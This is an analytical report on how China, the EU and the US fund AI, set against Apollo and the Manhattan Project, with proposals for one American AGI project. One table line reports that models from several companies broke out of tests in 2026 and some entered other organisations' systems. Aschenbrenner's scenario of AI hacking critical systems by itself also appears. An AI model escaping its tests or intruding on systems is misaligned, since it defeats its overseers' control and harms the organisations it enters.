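China's national fund for AI has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, spent more than twice that on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Companies pay for most of China's AI boom, as they do in the United States, but the Chinese government also finances start-ups and is trying to build a complete chip industry. The European Union has fewer large AI companies, so it is offering public money to attract private builders.

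### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment comes largely from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victories had contributed to the government's AI plan. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, adds that they used the words "Sputnik moment" and described officials immediately rethinking their AI strategy. Other evidence shows public and military interest. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main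 search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after the first match. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the game meant for command decisions.

AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for Chinese officials, but they were already moving in that direction. China's "Internet Plus" programme, which included AI, dates from 2015, before either match. Officials finished the plan on July 8, 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie lost, so that match can hardly have inspired it. The first match was early enough to have done so, but four months after it, in July 2016, the government announced 15 scientific "megaprojects" for 2030, and AI was not among them. The government added AI only in February 2017, after the Obama administration had published its own reports on AI, which some analysts think the Chinese drafters had read closely.

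China's AI plan sets no budget. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan's section on resources tells officials to "fully use existing finances" and gives the market the dominant role. The large sums in the plan are targets for the core AI industry's output, not government spending: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

Specialists who translated China's AI plan disagreed about it in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers wrote that it was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims and little explanation of how to reach them. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry was using AI to stay relevant while private companies led. Elsa Kania expected significant funding. She was eventually right, but most of the money came through investment funds that the plan had not created.

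AlphaGo therefore falls short of a Sputnik moment as this report uses the term. It changed what officials talked about, but nobody has traced a rapid rise in central funding to it, and there is little sign that it persuaded officials AGI was near.

### Counting the public money

China budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, about 0.9% of GDP, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That budget covers every field. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre funded by the American government, found that only about 1% of the money from China's main foundation for basic science went to AI in 2018. The same share of the whole 2025 budget would be 12 billion yuan. AI's share has probably risen since 2018, but even 5% would be only 0.04% of GDP.

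Much more public money goes into buying shares in companies through government guidance funds. These funds combine government capital with money raised from banks, state companies and private investors, and invest in firms that suit official goals. In *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang counts 7.7 trillion yuan of commitments to such funds over two decades, and reports that nearly a quarter of their capital went to "AI-related" firms between 2000 and 2023.

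The table compares these sums with China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. It assumes that the chip fund and the AI fund each spend their money over five years.

| Public money | Amount (yuan) | Period | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, if AI gets 1% of the science budget | 12 billion | 1 year | 0.01% |
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion | 5 years | 0.01% |
| National venture capital fund, all fields | 100 billion | 20 years | 0.004% |
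| National chip fund, third phase | 344 billion | 5 years | 0.05% |
| A quarter of all guidance-fund commitments | 1.9 trillion | 20 years | 0.07% |
| Bank of America's estimate for 2025 | 400 billion | 1 year | 0.29% |

VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* gives Bank of America's figure as $56 billion, which would be almost three-quarters of Apollo's peak share. The first two rows together come to about 0.02%, close to the upper limit for the Genesis Mission. So the highest estimate is about fifteen times the lowest.

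Much of that gap depends on what counts as AI. CSET had earlier estimated Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 at a few billion dollars. The Science and Technology Policy Institute looked at about 50% more spending under one of the same programmes but found much less AI spending, because it applied the US government's definition of AI instead of accepting projects' own descriptions. It is hard to reach $56 billion without including chips, local funds or spending by state-owned companies.

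The figures for the funds have further problems. The 7.7 trillion yuan is what investors have promised, which can be far more than they have paid in, and it includes infrastructure partnerships. Adding the funds together counts some money twice, because part of the AI fund came from the third chip fund. Headlines also combine public money with the private money it is meant to attract. For example, GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* gives $138 billion over 20 years for the venture capital fund, but the fund itself has 100 billion yuan, or $14 billion, and the rest is a target for what others will contribute.

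Nobody publishes a national total for subsidised computing in China. Some Chinese cities give small companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills, and some provinces offer data centres cheap electricity. A national plan to move computing to western provinces, where power costs less, led to proposals for more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Wang reports that many centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have dropped more than 100 projects.

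A reasonable guess is that China spends between 0.1% and 0.2% of GDP a year on AI and chips together, mostly on chips and on stakes in companies. That is a larger share than the United States has committed through Genesis, but well below Apollo's.

### What the companies spend

Tencent and Alibaba spent a combined 131.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI*). At that rate, they would spend about 0.36% of China's GDP in a year, nearly Apollo's peak share of US GDP. Tencent's capital spending accounted for 81.4 billion yuan of the total, more than six times as much as a year earlier (郑, 2026, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*).

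ByteDance, which developed TikTok, may spend more than either Tencent or Alibaba. In May it was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, largely out of its own profits, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). If it spends that much, and Tencent and Alibaba keep up their recent pace, the three companies will spend about 950 billion yuan in 2026. That is roughly 0.65% of China's GDP, or 1.6 times Apollo's peak share of US GDP. The five largest American builders expect to spend 2.4% of US GDP, which is larger than China's.

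China trails the United States by less in data-centre capacity than in spending. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports 28 gigawatts of capacity in China at the end of 2025 and 52 in the United States. Construction and labour are cheaper in China. But the capacity figures cover all data centres, including those not used for AI, and a gigawatt of older chips does less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest.

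The supply of chips also limits how much Chinese companies can usefully spend. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced new export controls. Three days later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its total investment plan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Wu also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% the following year, down from 53% in the latest quarter. More money from Beijing would not have removed this limit unless it produced more chips.

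### Is there a state AGI project?

The evidence for an Apollo-scale AI programme in China is mostly official language. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as today's language models. Xi Jinping has since called for a "whole-nation system" in AI, a phrase Chinese leaders use for concentrated national efforts like the one that produced the country's atomic bomb. Zhang and Huo (2025), a Tsinghua University professor and an official of the state planning agency, quoted him in the People's Daily. In the same sentence, however, Xi told the country to "stress application orientation", which points towards using AI in factories and hospitals.

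The city of Beijing also supports an institute for general AI, founded in 2020, which explores alternatives to large language models. Researchers at CSET treat such institutes as evidence that China takes AGI seriously. The institutes show that the state funds some AGI research, but not that it runs a crash programme. In 2023 the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

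The way China distributes its funding is better evidence, and it counts against a single project. Wang describes national funds that pass capital to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds often run by private investors. The national funds may plan for 15 or 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, which encourages companies to copy whatever already sells. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition among them a waste of computing power. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would be unlikely to spread scarce chips over so many near-identical models.

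The Chinese government's "AI+" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls AGI "a rare ambition" in China, held by the chief executive of Alibaba, a private company, and by DeepSeek, a private start-up.

China could still have a secret AGI project, as the US government kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress. But such a project would need many advanced chips, and China's largest private buyers are short of them. Most likely, Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government wants useful AI and has no AGI project of its own.

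The government still has more control over those companies than Washington has over American ones. Its treatment of three of them varies:

- **Alibaba** paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, at the start of a crackdown on technology companies. Officials now value its cloud business and its chips.
- **DeepSeek** grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early models. A few weeks after its R1 model caused alarm in Washington, its founder was among the entrepreneurs Xi invited to a televised meeting.
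- **Moonshot**, founded in 2023, raised much of its early money from private investors, including Alibaba. Like DeepSeek, it looks abroad for customers because competition at home has driven prices down.

All three must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Ding wrote in 2018 that the government was experimenting with party committees inside large technology companies and with "special management shares", small stakes that carry special rights. China AI Insight's *China's Strategic AI Moves*, a news digest that is not a strong source, reports tighter limits on foreign travel by AI staff. If it decided to, Beijing could probably use tools like these to merge its leading laboratories faster than Washington could merge its own.

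### Chips, the nearest thing to a crash programme

China's campaign to make its own advanced chips has three things its AI policy lacks: a specific goal, proof from foreign companies that the goal is achievable, and officials' fear of what will happen if they fail.

The hardest part is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A factory without EUV can print some fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

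China's first national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, mostly from the finance ministry and the China Development Bank, in 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The second phase raised 204 billion in 2019, the year the United States cut the phone and chip company Huawei off from American technology. The third raised 344 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT came out and Washington extended its restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry. China set up its national AI fund in January 2025, days after another round of American controls. The threat of losing foreign chips explains the timing of these funds better than any demonstration of AI does, although Wang connects the second phase with AlphaGo.

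The three phases total 687 billion yuan, or close to $100 billion. To match Apollo's peak share, China would have to spend about 560 billion yuan in a single year. This total excludes tax relief, local subsidies and low-interest loans, so the programme's true peak share is higher than the 0.05% in the table, but nobody has a reliable figure.

China's chip work is more coordinated than its funding of AI models, but it is not a single project like Apollo. The chip funds hold stakes in many companies, including the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA. The effort to build an EUV lithography machine comes closest to the Manhattan Project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country, and that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen.

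The results so far are mixed. According to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), SMIC made the most advanced Chinese chip of late 2025, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which performed like the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, July 2026) relays a report that China has developed its own DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, and reports that the EUV prototype has yet to make a chip.

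*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when China could make its own advanced lithography machines. It suggests the mid-2030s as a starting point for forecasts of commercial-scale production of the better DUV machines, and the late 2030s for EUV. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. State support and the chance to learn from ASML's choices could bring those dates forward. But chipmakers began using EUV for mass production around 2019. Despite knowing from the start that the method worked, China would be nearly twenty years behind on this forecast, compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to copy the atomic bomb.

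Lithography has plenty of what Levin and Maas call surface area, since separate teams can work on the light source, the mirrors and the moving stage. But the parts are useless until they work together with extreme precision, and engineers learn much of how to achieve that through years of running the machines in factories. More money can pay for more teams but cannot easily replace that experience.

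Chip design has gone faster. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, already sells computing on its M890 chip and plans to start mass-producing a successor, three times as powerful, in early 2027. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), an account of Alibaba's and Tencent's November calls with investors. Tencent's managers said that Chinese chips could already run finished models efficiently, and that every Chinese AI company would eventually depend on them. Both companies had reason to reassure shareholders days after the new American controls. But if they are right, the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market, which subsidies alone could not do.

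### Seven European gigafactories

In February 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion plan for four AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. She compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. The Commission did not open bidding until July 2026, by which time the plan had grown to seven centres and €30 billion.

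The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories is openly an attempt to catch up. In *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, McNeil (2026) reports that European leaders fear other countries could use Europe's dependence on foreign technology as a weapon. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. Each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times the power of the data centres now running in the EU. Together, the seven would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI centres.

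Public money would supply €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories, and the Commission hopes that private investors will add €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened. Even if governments spent the full €10 billion in one year, it would be about 0.05% of the EU's GDP, an eighth of Apollo's peak share. Amazon plans to spend as much as the whole €30 billion in about eight weeks of 2026. At Van Nieuwerburgh's American prices, €30 billion would pay for roughly 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, less than that of one of the largest single campuses. Electricity in Europe can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

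The EU is funding many projects, despite the comparison with CERN, whose members share one laboratory and decide together which machine to build. Companies will bid to build and operate up to seven gigafactories, and no central laboratory will direct their work towards a common model. Having several sites makes it easier to win support from member states, but it divides a sum that is already small. A company such as France's Mistral could rent computing power from the gigafactories and still have far less than its American competitors.

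Much of the money will also leave Europe, because the chips will be American. If the gigafactories divide their costs as American data centres do, about €20 billion of the €30 billion will go on computing equipment, which is twice the public contribution.

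## Proposals for one American AI project

No government has gathered its country's leading AI laboratories into a single project. But since 2024, several Americans have predicted that the US government will, and a congressional commission has asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Companies now spend so much that another $244 billion a year of public money, spread across the industry, would bring larger models forward by only about ten weeks. Merging the companies' computing power might bring those models forward by a year.

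### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called his main claim descriptive: whether or not anyone liked it, the government would end up in charge of the most advanced AI. He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. In 2025 or 2026 AI makes another startling advance. It outdoes people with PhDs at solving problems and brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
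2. Somebody sees a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that breaks into critical systems by itself or helps a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories may add to the alarm.
3. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. Between late 2026 and 2028 the project begins. The laboratories agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.
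5. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner pictured a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think a single project required outright nationalisation.

He had several reasons for thinking companies could not be left to finish the job. He doubted any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a finished model. He thought no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competing companies would also find it hard to pause to fix a safety problem, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to do so.

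| Prediction | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes PhDs at solving problems | 2025–26 | True in mathematics, where Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| AI earns big companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Nvidia alone sells data-centre products at a rate of $430 billion a year |
| AI frightens officials by hacking systems | Before the project | Models from several companies have broken out of tests, and some entered other organisations' systems |
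| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Officials have a voluntary test and an accord, but have proposed no such project |
| The project is under way | Late 2026–28 | No |

His technical predictions have been more accurate than his political ones. The hacking incidents of 2026 were close to what he had in mind, and officials responded but left the companies in charge. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented its accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

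Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, and he expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He drew on the Covid pandemic, when few American officials seemed worried in February 2020, yet Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Most of that money replaced lost income, so the precedent is weaker than it looks. Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme for vaccines, took roughly 0.1% of GDP, about a quarter of Apollo's peak share. Covid also filled American hospitals within weeks of the warnings, and AI has not yet affected so many voters so quickly.

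### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. On November 19, 2024, the commission published its annual report with a *2024 Executive Summary*. At the top of its *Recommendations*, it urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

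It asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign contracts lasting several years with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in military procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so an AI company with that rating would get chips or electrical transformers ahead of buyers without one. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had this kind of priority.

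The commission named no sum, and neither measure would merge rival companies' work, since several companies could hold contracts and high-priority orders at the same time. Despite its name, the programme would have resembled a large subsidy for the existing industry more than the Manhattan Project under General Groves.

Congress has not funded the AGI project. The commission can only advise, and Congress often ignores it. The commission's later reports emphasize other measures. In 2025 it asked for a national effort in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), and the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarizes the 30 recommendations of November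 2026, describes security checks on Chinese open-weight models and new conditions on chip exports, but no AGI project.

The commission may still support the AGI proposal. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who had discussed it with Axios (2025), were chair and vice chair when the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). They may have seen no point in repeating advice that Congress had not taken up.

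At least one member of Congress wanted better information first, and submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June that would have had the Pentagon set up a team to monitor China's progress towards AGI. American leaders badly misjudged German and Soviet progress, so such a team might be worth more than its small cost.

### Bills to slow the companies or own them

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing before the November elections except perhaps a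 weak measure on electricity costs.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for more oversight.

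Sanders had come closer to nationalisation in June by proposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He estimated that this would create a public fund of almost $7 trillion, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public, according to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The public would then own half of each company, but the companies would remain separate competitors.

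The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it did not belong in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer had already argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

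Sanders and Ackerman want public control to restrain the companies or share their profits. Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted it in order to reach AGI before China. People with such different aims could vote together to regulate the laboratories, but they would probably disagree about what a merged project should do.

### What $244 billion a year would buy

In a July 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho calculated what a national project could train if politics were no obstacle. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine private computing power, and spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak. That share, 0.8%, is $244 billion a year, or $732 billion over three years. The table follows their calculation for a 100-day training run.

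| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One year's spending | | $244 billion |
| Share that goes on hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with 30% more computing per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Operations per second for each dollar | 2.2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^22 a second |
| Seconds in 100 days | 8.64 × 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
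| Share of their theoretical speed that chips achieve | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| Gain from calculating with less precise numbers | 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

At Apollo's own peak share, about half of NASA's, the answer would be 6 × 10^28.

Berg and Ho made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming that one project got most of the AI chips in the United States. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023) and could complete about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates.

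A national project's training run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model when the estimate was made. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years from Grok 3's release in February 2025, until the second half of 2029. A national project would therefore reach that scale nearly two years ahead of the trend.

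Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did.

The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably too low. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among its assumptions, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its full power. Without that factor, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus gives a similar figure, about 18 gigawatts for $732 billion. Power plants larger than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, so putting all the chips on one site could be harder than the estimate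 implies. Spreading the training run over several sites would make the power easier to supply.

The spending of 2026 changes the result considerably. The largest technology companies' capital spending for 2025 to 2027 should come to $2.3 trillion, about three times what Berg and Ho gave their imaginary project. By the same calculation, that would buy 4 × 10^29 operations. This is an upper limit, because the total includes data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, and the training run would leave no chips for customers. But the companies are buying enough hardware for the national project without any help from Washington, although its ownership is divided among them.

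New public money would now make less difference. Adding $244 billion to the $777 billion of 2026 would raise the total by 31%, but an industry growing fourfold a year gains that much in about ten weeks. If the government gave it all to one company that was already spending $220 billion, as Amazon plans to, that company's budget would roughly double, an increase that takes about six months at the same growth rate. Either way, chipmakers might raise prices in response to the extra demand, as Berg and Ho warn.

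Berg and Ho calculated that combining the country's AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had. They assumed that the merged project would use the same fraction of its chips for its largest training run as a company does now, so it could keep serving customers. The multiple is still about four, or one year of growth, because no company accounts for much more than a quarter of planned spending in 2026.

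More computing power would not bring proportionally better models. Developers test new methods in a series of smaller runs before they risk a large one, and each test takes time. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and work than expected.

### Why Washington might leave them separate

The American government has seldom taken over an industry because of its military value. Tanks and missiles depend on steel and electricity, and the armed forces were early buyers of computers, yet private companies still produce most of each. Knowing how a power station works does not help anyone build a stealth bomber, so the Air Force can protect the bomber's designs without keeping power stations secret. Its contracts require companies to use cleared staff in locked buildings, and it secures supplies through priority orders. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state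 controls so much of the chain that produces them.

AI may turn out to be more like electricity. To be useful in war, a model needs classified intelligence, connections to weapons, and software for particular jobs. The Pentagon already knows how to protect those, and it can buy the model from whichever company offers the best one.

This argument is weakest on theft. A spy who copies a finished model gets the product of a training run that may have cost billions, without the construction work that would remain after stealing a power station's plans. If the model needs little extra software to design weapons or break into networks, guarding only the last few steps towards those uses protects very little. Contracting also depends on a company being willing to supply the government, and Anthropic has already refused the Pentagon some uses of Claude.

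The government could improve security without merging the laboratories. It could vet the staff and guard the data centres of each one separately, much as it protects secrets at competing aircraft makers. Even Aschenbrenner, in a footnote to *The Project*, called the version he expected unprecedentedly private for a weapon of mass destruction. The arguments that do depend on a merger are about pooling chips and being able to pause without a domestic rival catching up.

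Officials may also notice too late. If the first AI that alarms them can already do AI research, other companies may be only months from building their own. If several years pass between AI that can do most office jobs and AI that can improve itself, the government would have time to take control of the largest data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on AI policy about this in a three-hour workshop. The question concerned the first AI that makes research on AI methods ten times faster, on the assumption that it appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. The average forecast was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval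 of 11% to 61%. It divides as follows:

- 14% for a consortium of laboratories under government leadership
- 9% for a single private contractor
- 4% for a government laboratory
- 4% for a company that the government nationalises partway through
- 3% for a company that the government legally compels

Only the consortium clearly involves merging rivals, so the group gave a merger about one chance in seven.

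The history the forecasters consulted supports almost any answer, because AGI is both a megaproject and an advance in AI. Among the 35 American innovations that Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted into groups, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past advances in AI. The eleven forecasters are a small sample, and discussion hardly changed any of their forecasts. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a government project only a 13% chance, though their question used a different threshold. All these estimates predate the events of 2026, which could justify raising or lowering them, since hacking gave officials a reason to take control but they chose not to.

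The economist Sebastien Laye concluded that the workshop had "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, which is an odd conclusion to draw from its 34% figure. He makes a better practical point in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The leading researchers already work for a few private laboratories, so he wants the government to set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and provide security while the companies do the work. Participants in a policy exercise that RAND describes in *Infinite Potential* had similar preferences. When a fictional American AI company asked for government support, they often favoured capital investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive data.

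### Would a merger speed the work?

If pooling chips is worth about a year, a merger that delayed the research by more than a year would lose time overall.

Bureaucracy could easily delay the project by several months. The Genesis Mission waited eight months for a budget figure, even though it did not have to combine any companies. According to Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, the government is slow even to adopt AI and needs simpler purchasing rules and more modern computer systems. The best counterexample is the Manhattan Project, where General Groves settled two long-delayed decisions within two days of taking over. But he had wartime powers and almost no public scrutiny, and a president could not count on either today.

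Staff are a bigger risk. Aschenbrenner expects researchers on the project to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Many leading researchers are not American citizens, and others would object to the project's purpose. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A project in a military race might lose people like him first, and with them some of the expertise that was supposed to make a single project safer. But many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared Hitler, and recruitment would be much easier if AI researchers came to fear China as much.

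The effect of losing competition is harder to judge. Today one laboratory can back a bad idea without holding up the others, and customers soon notice which models work. A single project might put everything into one method, though it could pursue several at once, as the Manhattan Project did to produce bomb material. Competition can also spread money too thinly, as it did in the Soviet lunar programme, where rival bureaus divided funds that were already short. American AI companies are not short of money, so they can afford more duplication than the Soviet bureaus could.

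Merging would also let laboratories share methods they now hide from one another, and spare them from repeating each other's failed experiments. This could be worth as much as the chips, but nobody outside the companies can measure the benefit because the methods are secret.

A joint venture that pooled chips and left the research teams where they were would probably speed up the largest training runs. Moving everyone to a guarded site seems more likely to slow work for the first year or two. The project's leaders might also choose to go slower. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project continually assess whether it can control systems more intelligent than people, and keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it can't.

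### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a huge national programme but think the commission was wrong to model it on the Manhattan Project. That project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas AGI would be useful almost everywhere. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the country that spreads AI through its economy will gain the most, whoever invents it.

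They also fear that secrecy would turn the public against AI. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would win an openly military race. AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and construction, and they report that China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States.

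Their alternative is an open, civilian programme on the model of Apollo, with seven aims:

1. Spread AI through society, with education and local offices that help small businesses use it.
2. Fund practical uses in schools, health care, government and cyber defence.
3. Pay for research on approaches that companies neglect.
4. Invest in safety, and in protecting expensive models from theft.
5. Build a national store of data, including records of how experts solve problems.
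6. Expand energy production, especially nuclear power.
7. Use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

Almost none of this would concentrate capability. Chessen and Martell do not propose to merge laboratories, pool their chips or build one model. Their third aim would spread research over more approaches, and they think trying to restrict knowledge of AGI would probably fail. A government could spend the same share of GDP on their plan as the US spent on Apollo without creating one unified project. The large companies would probably gain most from cheaper electricity and better data because they have the most chips, but their competitors would gain too.

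The Apollo program was more like the Manhattan Project than Chessen and Martell suggest, with one agency in charge and a single goal. The scholarships and spin-offs they admire were by-products. Apollo also wasn't a good example of public trust, since it rarely had majority support.

Apollo's history also gives little support to their hope that a peaceful, scientific framing would calm relations with China, since Kennedy's main reason for the Moon landing was to beat the Soviet Union. Without a rival to beat, they would have to persuade Congress to fund their seven aims on merit. Programmes for education, energy and small business can win funding that way, but their budgets rarely reach 0.4% of GDP within a few years.

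## Whether funding gives one project a lasting lead

A project's lead is the time the next project takes to reach the same capability. A government could triple the speed of its AGI project and still shorten that lead, because its rivals may speed up too. Even a long lead may not bring lasting power. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from building one. The best American AI models are now only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lead that short would matter most if AI took over much of AI research, because a few months could then bring years of progress.

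### What a decisive advantage would take

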